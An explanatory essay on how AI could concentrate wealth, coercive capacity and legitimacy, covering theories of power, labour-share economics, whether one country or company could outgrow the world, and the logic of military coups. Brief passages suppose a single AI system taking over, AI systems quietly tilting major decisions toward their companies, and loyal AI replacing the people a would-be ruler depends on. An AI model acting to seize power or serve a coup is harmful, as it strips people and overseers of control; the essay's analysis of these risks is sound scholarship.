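# How AI could concentrate wealth, coercive capacity and legitimacy

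## What power is and what it means for it to be concentrated

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will leave a small number of people, companies or states with far more power than everyone else. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and some of the confusion comes from the word "power", which covers several different things. A very rich company can buy what it wants, including other companies. An army can hurt people who do not comply. A trusted court has little money and few if any troops, and people follow its rulings largely because they believe it has the right to make them. An AI system that made its owner enormously rich would not automatically give the owner an army or convince anyone that the owner ought to rule.

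### Power over others and power to do things

Discussions of power usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will even if others resist. That probability can come from any source, including money, weapons, charm and official position. Weber found this concept so broad that he also defined a narrower one, *Herrschaft*, the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has *Herrschaft* only if its managers can give those banks orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain.

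The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), tried to make the idea precise enough for research. In his account A has power over B so far as A can get B to do what B would not have done anyway. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would keep to the right without him. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over them. Dahl's other example is a student who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the teacher changes nothing, but a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in 100. Dahl measures the teacher's power, *M*, as the difference between two probabilities:

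*M* = P(student reads, given the threat) − P(student reads, given no threat) = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

If the two probabilities are equal, *M* is zero and there is no power. *M* can also be negative, as when a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably leads the son to go swimming instead. Each value of *M* applies to one act and one response, so the same teacher may have no power over how the student votes. For that reason, Dahl saw no general way to rank a teacher who can bring ten students to a Friday examination against a police department that can stop half the illegal parking on nearby streets.

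Weber and Dahl both describe "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Another tradition starts from "power to", the ability to bring about an effect, whether or not anybody objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) cites Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as their present means to some future good, and Hannah Arendt, who defined power as people's ability to act together. Philosophers disagree about how the two relate. Some treat power over as one kind of power to, the capacity to impose one's will on others. Hanna Pitkin thought they were different concepts that no single account should merge. The political theorist Steven Lukes at first rejected definitions based on power to, because he thought they hid the conflict that makes power worth studying, but he later defined power as a capacity himself.

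The difference matters in practice with AI. A laboratory whose AI systems find a new vaccine gains power to do something, without necessarily taking anything from anyone else. In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff similarly distinguishes a group's collective power (how well it can reach its common goals) from distributive power (who has power over whom). He adds that without collective power there would be nothing worth fighting over. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, suggests that the two senses differ mainly in economic life, since military, ideological and political power are closer to zero-sum. That seems right for rival armies but is less convincing for politics, where an honest tax office lets a government do more without reducing what its citizens can do.

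*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by the AI governance researchers Stead and Hobbs, adapts Weber to give a definition that covers both senses: power is an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including against resistance. Four forms of power matter most for the argument about AI. Wealth is claims on assets and the income they yield, along with rights to control those assets. Coercive capacity is the ability to make others comply by force or a credible threat of harm. Goal-achieving capacity is the ability to carry out large and varied projects, whether or not anyone resists. Legitimacy, in its descriptive sense, is the belief among people subject to a power that its holder has a right to it; in its normative sense, it concerns whether the holder actually has that right. Public standing, the esteem or trust an actor enjoys, is close to legitimacy, but an actor such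 as a popular singer can have a great deal of it without any claim to rule.

### Two mistakes about power

Political scientists have long argued over how to tell who is powerful. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes two errors that governments and scholars repeatedly make when they try.

He calls one of them the exercise fallacy, which is confusing power with its successful use. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, yet few people would say it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Power is a capacity, a chance of prevailing, and an actor with a good chance can still lose. Observers can confirm a capacity only by seeing its effects, so evidence about power that nobody has yet used is always indirect.

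The other error, the vehicle fallacy, confuses power with the resources that produce it. Kitchen compares such resources to a bottle of whisky, which makes people drunk only if they drink it, with results that depend on the drinker and the company. Dahl had made much the same point when he called the base of an actor's power "inert". For example, a president's veto and the jobs he can hand out don't change a senator's vote until he uses them to make a threat or a promise.

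The vehicle fallacy is easy to commit in the debate about AI because the resources are easy to count. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures measure resources. To know what Nvidia could make anyone do, we would also need to know how quickly its customers could find another supplier, and what would happen if a government ordered it to sell or not to sell. The exercise fallacy is just as easy to commit. Even if no AI company has yet overruled a government on an important matter, it would not follow that none could.

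### What concentration adds

Kitchen calls power concentrated when one actor, or relatively few, can strongly affect a wide range of others or the ones that matter most. Concentration can come from sheer quantity, as with the United States, which has more military aircraft than the next five countries together. It can also come from technology that others lack, as with China's lead in ultra-high-voltage electricity transmission, or from a central place in a network, such as the dollar's in world payments. Power is dispersed when no actor stands out much in its ability to affect the rest, even if the actors are not equal.

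The total amount of power is separate from how concentrated it is. If every country's economy doubled in size, the world would have twice the wealth, but it would be no more concentrated than before. A war that destroyed every army but one would reduce the world's total coercive capacity and leave nearly all of what remained with the surviving army.

Inequality is also a broader notion, because it describes the whole spread from top to bottom. It can grow without giving any small group control, as when the richer half of a country pulls away from the poorer half. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day while the three richest men hold around $1 trillion. Yet by her figures no country earns more than a quarter of world output (the LessWrong map puts the United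 States at 26%), and no company earns as much as 1%. Even that company figure overstates Walmart's share, because it compares the firm's revenue ($680 billion) with world GDP ($110 trillion), and revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers. On these numbers the world is very unequal, but no single holder of wealth comes close to outweighing the rest.

Most people can also lose power without it becoming concentrated. If many AI systems with different aims and no common controller came to run most firms and government offices, humans would lose power to many new holders. That would be a power shift. If a single AI system took over instead, the shift would also be a concentration of power. The 80,000 Hours profile covers only human holders, though it acknowledges that the boundary is blurred and that many scenarios involve both human and AI holders. The distinction between a shift and a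 concentration affects which remedies would help, because breaking up a monopoly reduces concentration but does little for people whom many competing AI systems have made unnecessary.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as something individuals possess in larger or smaller amounts. In her view, as *Feminist Perspectives on Power* summarises it, power is a relation that exists only in action. She also thought that in societies such as the United States, power is widely dispersed but domination persists. Her objection applies to any account that adds power up like money. It is weaker against a definition of power as a capacity, which requires only that some actors can get their way with far more people, and on far more matters, than others can. But she was right that some members of a society can be dominated without a small group at the top directing it,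 and somebody looking only for concentrated power would miss that.

Whether power is concentrated also depends on which actors one compares. Dahl's actors could be individuals, groups, offices, governments or nation-states. Writers on AI compare people within an organisation, companies, or states, and power can become concentrated at one of these levels but not at another. If AI replaces most of a company's staff, the few who remain gain power inside the company even if it has a dozen equal competitors. If one country's economy outgrows all the others, power among states becomes more concentrated, but that country's voters and courts may keep as much power as they had. A safeguard at one level can also do harm at another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

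### Why AI might concentrate power

Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, according to 80,000 Hours. Weber observed that a ruler normally needs a reliably obedient staff to direct a considerable number of people, and that habit, pay and personal loyalty are not enough to secure one unless the staff also believe in the ruler's right to command. The people a leader depends on can ask for something in return. Workers can bargain, soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay an order they dislike. AI labour may do none of these things, and whoever controls enough of it would need to pay or persuade far fewer people. Stead and Hobbs call the loss of this leverage "human redundancy". They pair it with "unitary leadership", in which a head of state or company uses loyal AI systems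 to do what once took the support of generals, senior officials or a board.

There are serious reasons to doubt that this will happen. AI may never become good enough to replace people so widely, or work that only humans can do may become the bottleneck and rise in value. Commercial competition may keep strong models within reach of ordinary customers. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law, and an AI workforce might then refuse an unlawful order, much as soldiers can. 80,000 Hours gives most of these reasons itself, and adds that electorates, civil society and the media will fight hard to keep the power they have now, provided they can tell what is going on.

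### Extreme concentration

Monopolies and authoritarian governments are familiar, and AI could produce more of them without producing anything new in kind. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for scenarios that meet three conditions together:

- **Acquisition.** AI enables a single actor or a small group to gain power. It might do so through better models than anyone else has, through control of chips and data centres, or through a combination of AI with some older advantage, such as a government's security service.
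- **Disempowerment.** The group uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely, whether by political, economic, military or epistemic means (the last being control over what people know and believe).
- **Entrenchment.** The new order sustains itself and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Human redundancy and unitary leadership belong here, along with a lead in AI that no rival can close, values fixed in AI systems that outlast any one ruler, and a society's dependence on the technology.

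A company that took most of the world's income for five years and then lost its lead to a competitor would not meet the entrenchment condition. A dictator who used AI to make himself impossible to remove in one small country would probably not meet the disempowerment condition, since Stead and Hobbs appear to mean the disempowerment of a majority of the world's people. The conditions can be met without a coup. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar pointed to more gradual ways a small elite could come to control important decisions.

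The condition about disempowerment is in tension with Kitchen's warning against the exercise fallacy. Stead and Hobbs hold that power gained through AI must "actually be exercised" against others before it causes harm. Suppose a small group acquires the means to overrule every government but does not use them. Under the three conditions, extreme concentration has not yet happened. It has happened under the shorter definition in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's announcement of her profile, because a small group of humans already holds unchecked power over everyone else. An invented scenario in her profile falls between the two. By 2035 the executives of two AI companies could openly take over the council that governs American AI, but they don't need to, because their companies' AI systems already tilt every major decision their way. Power used like this leaves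 few traces, so an observer who waited for an open confrontation before calling it concentrated might never see one.

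## Wealth: how AI could shift income and ownership to a few

Forecasts of AI-driven concentration usually begin with money. If machines take over work that people now do, the income workers now earn would go to the machines' owners, who might be few. This worry is two centuries old. The economist Paul Krugman recounts that David Ricardo had changed his mind about machinery by 1821, when he wrote that substituting it for human labour "is often very injurious" to labourers.

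### Income, wealth and control

Income is what someone receives over a period, and wealth is what they own at a given moment. A surgeon who spends her whole salary has a high income and little wealth. A start-up founder may own valuable shares but have almost no income until he sells them. Control is the right to decide how to use an asset. It often comes with ownership, but companies can separate the two. A teacher whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares indirectly owns a small part of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, but she has no say in how either company is run.

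Ownership and control are unusually separate at AI companies. OpenAI used to cap investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to a non-profit. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* described this arrangement as about as socially responsible as an AI company can be. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit received about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, while Microsoft received a slightly larger stake without that right. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns a small minority of the shares but has most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the right to choose a majority of the board.

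These control rights can be weaker than they look. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after employees and investors revolted. Still, because ownership and control are separate, an AI company's profits could spread across millions of pension savers while a handful of people decided what its systems do. A tax on large fortunes would not change who made those decisions.

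### How the labour share can fall

The labour share is the fraction of total income paid for work. Whether more capital raises or lowers it depends on how easily firms can replace workers with equipment, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2.

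A production function with constant elasticity of substitution turns this into arithmetic. If *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is a constant that sets how much capital matters, output is

*Y* = [*a* *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If markets are competitive, so that each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, the two incomes stand in the ratio

capital income ÷ labour income = [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × (*K*/*L*)^((σ−1)/σ)

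Suppose workers start with 60% of income and owners with 40%, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' is 0.67, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. With σ = 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises by a factor of the square root of 10, to 2.1, and the labour share falls to about 32%. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and the labour share rises to about 94%. With σ = 1, the labour share stays at 60%. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) explains that in this case firms respond to a fall in the relative cost of capital by using proportionately more of it, so the two effects cancel.

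| Elasticity | Labour share after | Output per worker | Wage | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | × 1.6 | × 2.4 | × 0.24 |
| 1 | 60% | × 2.5 | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| 2 | 32% | × 3.5 | × 1.9 | × 5.9 |

In the top row, the owners have ten times the capital but a quarter of the income. Trammell and Patel explain this in *Capital in the 22nd Century* with the example of a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any one owner who digs another oasis earns more. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, so the owners earn less and everyone who drinks the water benefits. The return on capital falls in the same way when there are too few workers to use it.

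Now suppose that the richest 1% of people receive 35% of all capital income and 10% of all labour income. At the start they get 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10%, or 20% of total income. With an elasticity of 2 they end up with about 27%, and with an elasticity of 0.5 about 12%. Even if the labour share fell to zero, they would get only 35%, their share of capital income. For the figure to go higher, ownership would have to become more concentrated, or rich people's assets would have to do better than other people's.

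Trammell and Patel expect the second of these. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and a modest house in Kansas City doesn't help build robots or run data centres. Shares in companies do, and by Trammell and Patel's figures the wealthiest 1% of Americans owned 54% of publicly traded stock in 2023, while the bottom half owned 1%. If the top 1% received 54% of capital income in the example above, and nothing else changed, their share of all income would be about 40% instead of 27%.

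Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. In the bottom row of the table, the wage nearly doubles while the labour share nearly halves. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a competitive economy with constant returns to scale has a labour share at which wages are highest, and that this share depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. When the labour share is above that level, further automation raises wages while lowering the share; when it is below, automation presumably lowers both. Workers could therefore become much richer than they are today and still fall far behind the owners, which matters if one cares about power over others.

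Most evidence puts the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the finding that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. This is why economists mostly rejected Thomas Piketty's argument, in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century*, that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely unless wars or taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel also think Piketty was wrong about the past, but they claim that sufficiently capable AI and robots would push the elasticity above 1 and make him right about the future. Estimates from past data cannot settle whether AI would do this, because the machines in those data always needed people to run them.

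### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

The American labour share is at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.8% of output in the last quarter of 2025, then the lowest in its series. The bureau first reported 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a preliminary third-quarter figure of 53.0%, again the lowest since the series began in 1947, so the bureau had apparently revised its second-quarter figure upwards. A Commerce Department measure is lower because it divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that on this measure 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

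It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The labour share falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay, whatever the cause, as econjared points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 2.1% and real hourly pay 1.0%. A falling share is therefore weaker evidence of AI's effect than Haver Analytics suggests when it calls it the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents. The decline began around 2000, long before language models. Some of it may reflect the way statisticians measure income rather than a real change, and Noahpinion's *Roundup 86* points to work by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on how much. For example, a business owner who works in her own firm can take what is really pay for her work as profit.

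Jobs data are also ambiguous. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, researchers at the Dallas Federal Reserve found that total US employment had grown about 2.5% since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They also found that employment had fallen 5% in computer systems design and related services and 1% in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI, but they found no meaningful link between an occupation's exposure and its wage growth. Much of the public worry is about young people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could destroy half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within about five years. Sector totals can't test that prediction, because a firm that stops hiring graduates but keeps its older staff shrinks only slowly.

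Wealth figures are even weaker evidence of AI's effects so far. Trammell and Patel give the United States a Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they estimate well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. These figures indicate who stands to gain if AI makes companies more valuable, but they don't measure how much of any fortune came from AI. Trammell and Patel also note that wealth has been more concentrated than income in every time and place on record.

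### Who would collect the gains

A larger capital share could enrich people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Suppose an AI system saves a German factory €100 million a year. If only one company can supply such a system, it can charge the factory nearly €100 million. If five companies can, they will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running the system, and the factory will keep most of the saving. If the factory's competitors also have the technology, the factory will have to cut its own prices, and its customers will gain. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a similar argument about American AI firms that sell services to German manufacturers.

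In the past, the customers of a new technology have mostly gained more from it than its developers or owners. Trammell and Patel observe that railways enriched the people who could now buy and sell goods over long distances more than they enriched rail engineers or railway owners, though they add that developers of a new technology tend to keep more of the value they create than the average firm does. Suppliers can also gain, because they receive what developers spend on chips, buildings and electricity. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to an estimate cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Because developers spend so much on supplies, their revenue is a poor guide to how much they keep.

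A country can gain a lot from a narrow advantage. Even Nvidia depends on minerals that China supplies, and the American and Chinese governments have both used export controls to exploit such dependencies. Other countries may gain mainly by using AI well. In the second half of 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the heaviest users of generative AI, while the United States ranked 24th. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the countries that build the leading models will not necessarily benefit most. That seems right while several companies sell models of similar quality, but it would no longer hold if one developer pulled far ahead and refused to sell, or sold only at a monopoly price.

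### Would inequality freeze?

Today people without capital can still get rich by working or by starting a company. The blog No Set Gauge, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, argues that this would no longer be possible once AI did all the work, including the work of entrepreneurs. Everyone would have an equally good AI adviser and earn the same return, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and the ranking on the day of the transition would last forever. Trammell and Patel go further and expect inequality to keep growing, because the rich save more and earn more on their savings. They argue that it would settle at a fixed level, with an income Gini of perhaps 0.95, only if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

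Both versions require capital to replace labour almost completely. Albrecht's main objection is that an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 is far from enough for this. Labour would become worthless only if the elasticity were infinite and people had no comparative advantage in any task. Otherwise, the labour share reaches zero only if capital accumulates without limit, and people keep accumulating capital only while the return covers depreciation plus the compensation they want for delaying consumption.

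In the example with an elasticity of 2, whether the labour share falls to zero depends on the return to capital, the depreciation rate and the return savers require. Suppose capital at first earns 15% a year before depreciation. The return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 40% of its starting level, which is 6%. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers want 4% on top, the return has to be at least 9%. Accumulation then stops when capital per worker has grown ninefold, and workers still get a third of all income. If better technology doubles every return, the floor becomes 12%, which is above the required 9%, so capital grows forever and the labour share goes to zero. But fast progress also makes older machines obsolete. If that raises depreciation to 10%, the required return becomes 14%, which is above the 12% floor, so accumulation eventually stops.

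Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% after full automation, which would clear almost any such hurdle. They also cite a finding that specialised AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, which would raise the hurdle. Albrecht's middle case, in which the capital share rises to 60% or 70% and stays there, is at least as plausible as labour's share falling to zero, and would already make the economy very different from today's.

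The assumption of equal returns is probably false, and the differences make the outcome worse. Large investors can afford better research and can buy into private companies that small savers can't reach. In the United States, the share of corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently, according to Trammell and Patel. If one family earns 8% a year and another earns 6%, and both reinvest everything, the first family's wealth doubles relative to the second's about every 37 years. The same happens if both earn 8% but the second family spends a quarter of it. AI might narrow the gap in returns, for instance by lowering the cost of pooling small savings or valuing an unlisted company, but it would do nothing about differences in saving.

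A permanent ranking also requires that fortunes pass intact from one generation to the next. Big families have broken up many fortunes. With four children in each generation, a grandchild inherits a sixteenth. That reduces inequality only if the rich have more children than everyone else, and as Astral Codex Ten notes, some rich people would not divide their money. Heirs also squander money, but Trammell and Patel expect families to make more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital. They add that in a fully automated economy, a family that did spend it could almost never earn it back.

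In *Dos Capital*, Zvi challenges the assumption that humans will go on owning the capital. Trammell and Patel take for granted that people stay in charge and that courts enforce property claims of unlimited size. Zvi argues that if the law let AI systems own property, they would be the best investors and would end up with nearly everything. If it did not, he thinks, they would find it hard to do business. He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows if their unstated assumptions hold, but he finds the resulting world too incoherent to plan for. His objection leaves the economics intact but shows that the argument covers only inequality among humans in a future where humans have kept control.

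Voters and governments could most directly overturn the premise about redistribution. Trammell and Patel themselves think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as an incentive to work, and because voters resent inherited income more than wages. Zvi says a small tax on a vastly larger economy could keep everyone comfortable, though it would leave the ranking of fortunes unchanged. The harder problem is that once robot factories can run without local workers, owners can put new ones wherever taxes are lowest. Trammell and Patel therefore conclude that only a progressive tax on capital with strong international coordination would contain inequality. Albrecht replies that until labour is actually worthless, such a tax hurts workers by leaving them with less capital to work with. In the example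 above, the wage nearly doubled only because capital had grown tenfold. Whether rich owners could block the tax depends on how wealth turns into political influence, which is a separate question.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The same compounding could happen between countries. Suppose one country produces 25% of world output and grows 20 percentage points a year faster than everyone else (in continuous rates). Its output starts at one third of the rest of the world's, and to have 99% of the total it needs 99 times the rest. The time this takes is

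*t* = ln(99 ÷ ⅓) ÷ 0.20 = ln(297) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 28 years

It would pass half of world output after five and a half years and 90% after about sixteen.

The 25% is roughly the American share, and starting from the LessWrong map's 26% would shorten the wait by only about three months. Comparisons that adjust for local prices give the United States a smaller share, but even starting at 15% would lengthen the wait only to about 32 years. The growth gap matters far more. Output per head in the richest economies has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, so a lead of 20 points is ten times normal growth. With a lead of 2 points, the wait would be 285 years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 points a year to US productivity growth, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expected a total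 productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years. The gap also has to last, because if other countries caught up with the leader's growth rate after five years, the leader's share would stop at about 48%.

Forethought does not assume a fixed gap. It starts from the idea that once AI and robots can do all work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, which buys still more labour. In the simplest version, growth is proportional to the size of the economy:

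*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. An economy twice the size of another grows twice as fast from the start, and the gap between them widens by itself. Under ordinary exponential growth at a common rate, a country eight times as big as another stays eight times as big.

Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate like this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review, defines explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. It concludes that high confidence is unwarranted because growth models have to be applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

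Even with accelerating growth, the largest country would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest of the world. If it had only 25%, the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another, because they would then behave like a single economy with 75%. Forethought thinks reaching the required share is plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and the United States and its allies already have more than half. The leader would also have to replace its imports, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, and accept a temporary loss of output while it did so.

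The objection Forethought takes most seriously to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest is diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries. Countries that are behind can copy, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, and copying is easier than inventing. American AI companies would want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and the robots built there would build more robots. To stop this, a government would have to forbid profitable sales by its own companies for years. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that spying and leaks would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. That may be true, but customers could still take robots apart and copy them. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only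 if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and is unsure whether any country would do so.

Poorer countries could fall behind without any such plan. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because imported equipment made their many workers much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to depend mainly on its starting capital. Natural resources would help only a little, since they earn about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

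Forethought also considers whether a single company could do it, and finds this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then, before rivals caught up, more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would pass that total in nine months if its capital doubled every month, or in almost nine years if it doubled every year. Forethought originally estimated yearly doubling for the period after human-level AI, but now thinks faster doubling is more likely. The company would have to keep its own government from stepping in throughout, and the government would have an obvious reason to step in, because a company with that much industry could also build weapons.

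## Coercive capacity: force that no longer needs many people

AI could concentrate coercive capacity mainly by doing the work of the people who use weapons. Without AI, a company rich enough to build an army's worth of weapons would still need people to use them.

### What coercion is

The philosopher Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes coercion from persuasion and manipulation by its use of force or threats. A mayor who convinces shopkeepers that a curfew is wise has persuaded them. If she pays them to close early, she has bought their compliance. If she threatens to jail anyone who stays open, she has coerced them.

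The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Robert Nozick's influential 1969 conditions for when a threat coerces. P coerces Q not to do A if P wants to stop Q from doing A, P tells Q that doing A will have a consequence that makes it worse for Q than not doing it, Q believes P, and Q holds back at least partly because of the threat. If Q does A anyway, P has only attempted coercion.

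Threats can be hard to tell from offers. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* describes two baselines for separating them, which are what the recipient of a proposal could expect to happen without it and what the recipient is morally owed. Suppose a company that runs a hospital's AI systems says it will switch them off unless the hospital drops a lawsuit. The hospital expected the service to continue, so this is a threat by the first baseline. If the contract has expired and the company owes the hospital nothing, then by the second baseline it is an offer to keep supplying the service in return for dropping the lawsuit. John Stuart Mill thought that shutting people out of earning a living could control them as effectively as prison, so economic pressure can come very close to coercion without any force.

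In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. An army can seize a bridge or drive people out by strength alone, but "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." To make people work or pay taxes, it has to threaten them. They must know what it wants and believe that it will hurt them if they refuse and spare them if they comply. Schelling's example is a hold in unarmed combat that hurts a prisoner until he walks to jail.

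A group needs more than destructive ability to control a place. Schelling observed during the Cold War that nobody thought the Russians could take Chicago, though nobody doubted they could destroy buildings and people there. Similarly, a group with a terrible weapon could kill many people and still be unable to collect taxes or run a port.

Automation would let brute force achieve more. A conqueror who needs local people to mine copper has to keep them alive and get them to work, but if robots can do the mining, seizing the mine is enough. Machines are also hard to intimidate. Schelling noted that a driver can't make an unmanned vehicle give way by threatening a collision. Similarly, a crowd that could frighten or shame riot police couldn't do the same to robots.

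### Why force has needed cooperation

Hannah Arendt thought that no government had ever rested on violence alone. In a passage reproduced in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) also repeated an incorrect forecast that robots would replace human soldiers "within a very few years".

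Military coups show how much force depends on what its users believe about one another. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that he saw coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what that will be. He rejected the idea that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. According to War on the Rocks, most of his interviewees told him that they chose the side that was more likely to win and that their own politics had little to do with it.

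A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer who joins a failed coup loses 30 (prison or death) and an officer who resists a successful one loses 10 (his career). If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining costs him 30(1 − *p*) on average and resisting costs him 10*p*. He joins if

30(1 − *p*) < 10*p*, which means *p* > 0.75

If all the officers think a coup is 90% likely to succeed, they all join and it succeeds, but if they all think it is 10% likely, they all resist and it fails. This calculation doesn't depend on what they think of the government. Expectations decide the outcome, so coup leaders work hard to look as though they have already won. This may also be why coups led by senior officers succeed more often, a pattern that Australian Outlook reports from Singh's data.

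In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the forecaster Tom Davidson draws on Singh's theory to argue that a tenth of an army can prevail over the rest, even if most of the rest prefer the old government, as long as they don't know that others share their preference. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, goes further. In his model, success depends on arms, command and being close to the centre of power, and having more people adds nothing. He also argues that the success rate stays near one half because plotters wait until the odds justify the risk of hanging. The rate therefore reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. If he is right, AI that made coups easier might lead to more attempts rather than a higher success rate.

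Soldiers can also fail a ruler without turning on him, by declining to stop a popular uprising, as Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. A dictator needs an army strong enough to defeat a revolt, but that army might turn on him instead. Machines that reliably obeyed him would remove both risks.

Rulers also have to keep their supporters satisfied after they take power. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) built what became known as selectorate theory around two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a modern democracy, *S* is the electorate. In a dictatorship, *W* may be a handful of generals and party bosses.

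In their example, a leader has $1,000 and could spend it all on a public good, such as clean water, worth $20 to every member of society. If she needs 10 supporters, she can instead pay them $100 each, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can pay them only $10 each, and they will prefer the water. The two options are worth the same to supporters when she needs 50 of them. The model also explains why supporters stay loyal. Someone who defects to a challenger has only about a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the challenger's eventual coalition. With 10 places and 20 candidates that chance is one half, but with 1,000 candidates it is 1%, so a defector would probably lose their private payments.

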